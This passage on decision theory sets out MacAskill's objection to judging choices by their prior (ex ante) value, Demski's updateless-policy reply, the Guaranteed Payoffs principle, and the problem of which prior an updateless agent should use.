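William MacAskill, who devised the case of the bomb in the left-hand box, disputes the standard of ex ante value itself. Demski had told him that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should do well when judged by the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill replied with a choice between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. If you expected to prefer avocado but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, going by the prior seems to mean taking the avocado, which is plainly wrong.

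Demski answered that an updateless agent uses the prior to rank policies, not individual sandwiches. As in the umbrella example, the policy that is best in advance makes your action depend on what you learn, so you take the hummus, as an updating agent would.

This answers the example but not MacAskill's more general worry. He defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of every option's payoff should choose the option with the highest one. An agent that pays Omega after seeing heads violates this principle. Defenders of paying have to explain why the agent's prior matters more than what it now knows.

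Anyone who defends updateless choice as a standard also has to say whose prior it uses. Paying is the better policy according to someone who knows Omega's terms but not the result of the toss, and the agent in Nesov's story was never in that position. Its earlier self had never heard of Omega and might have thought a predictor that rewards refusal was just as likely. With unlimited computing power, the agent could work out the best policy for any prior, but it would still have to decide which prior to use.
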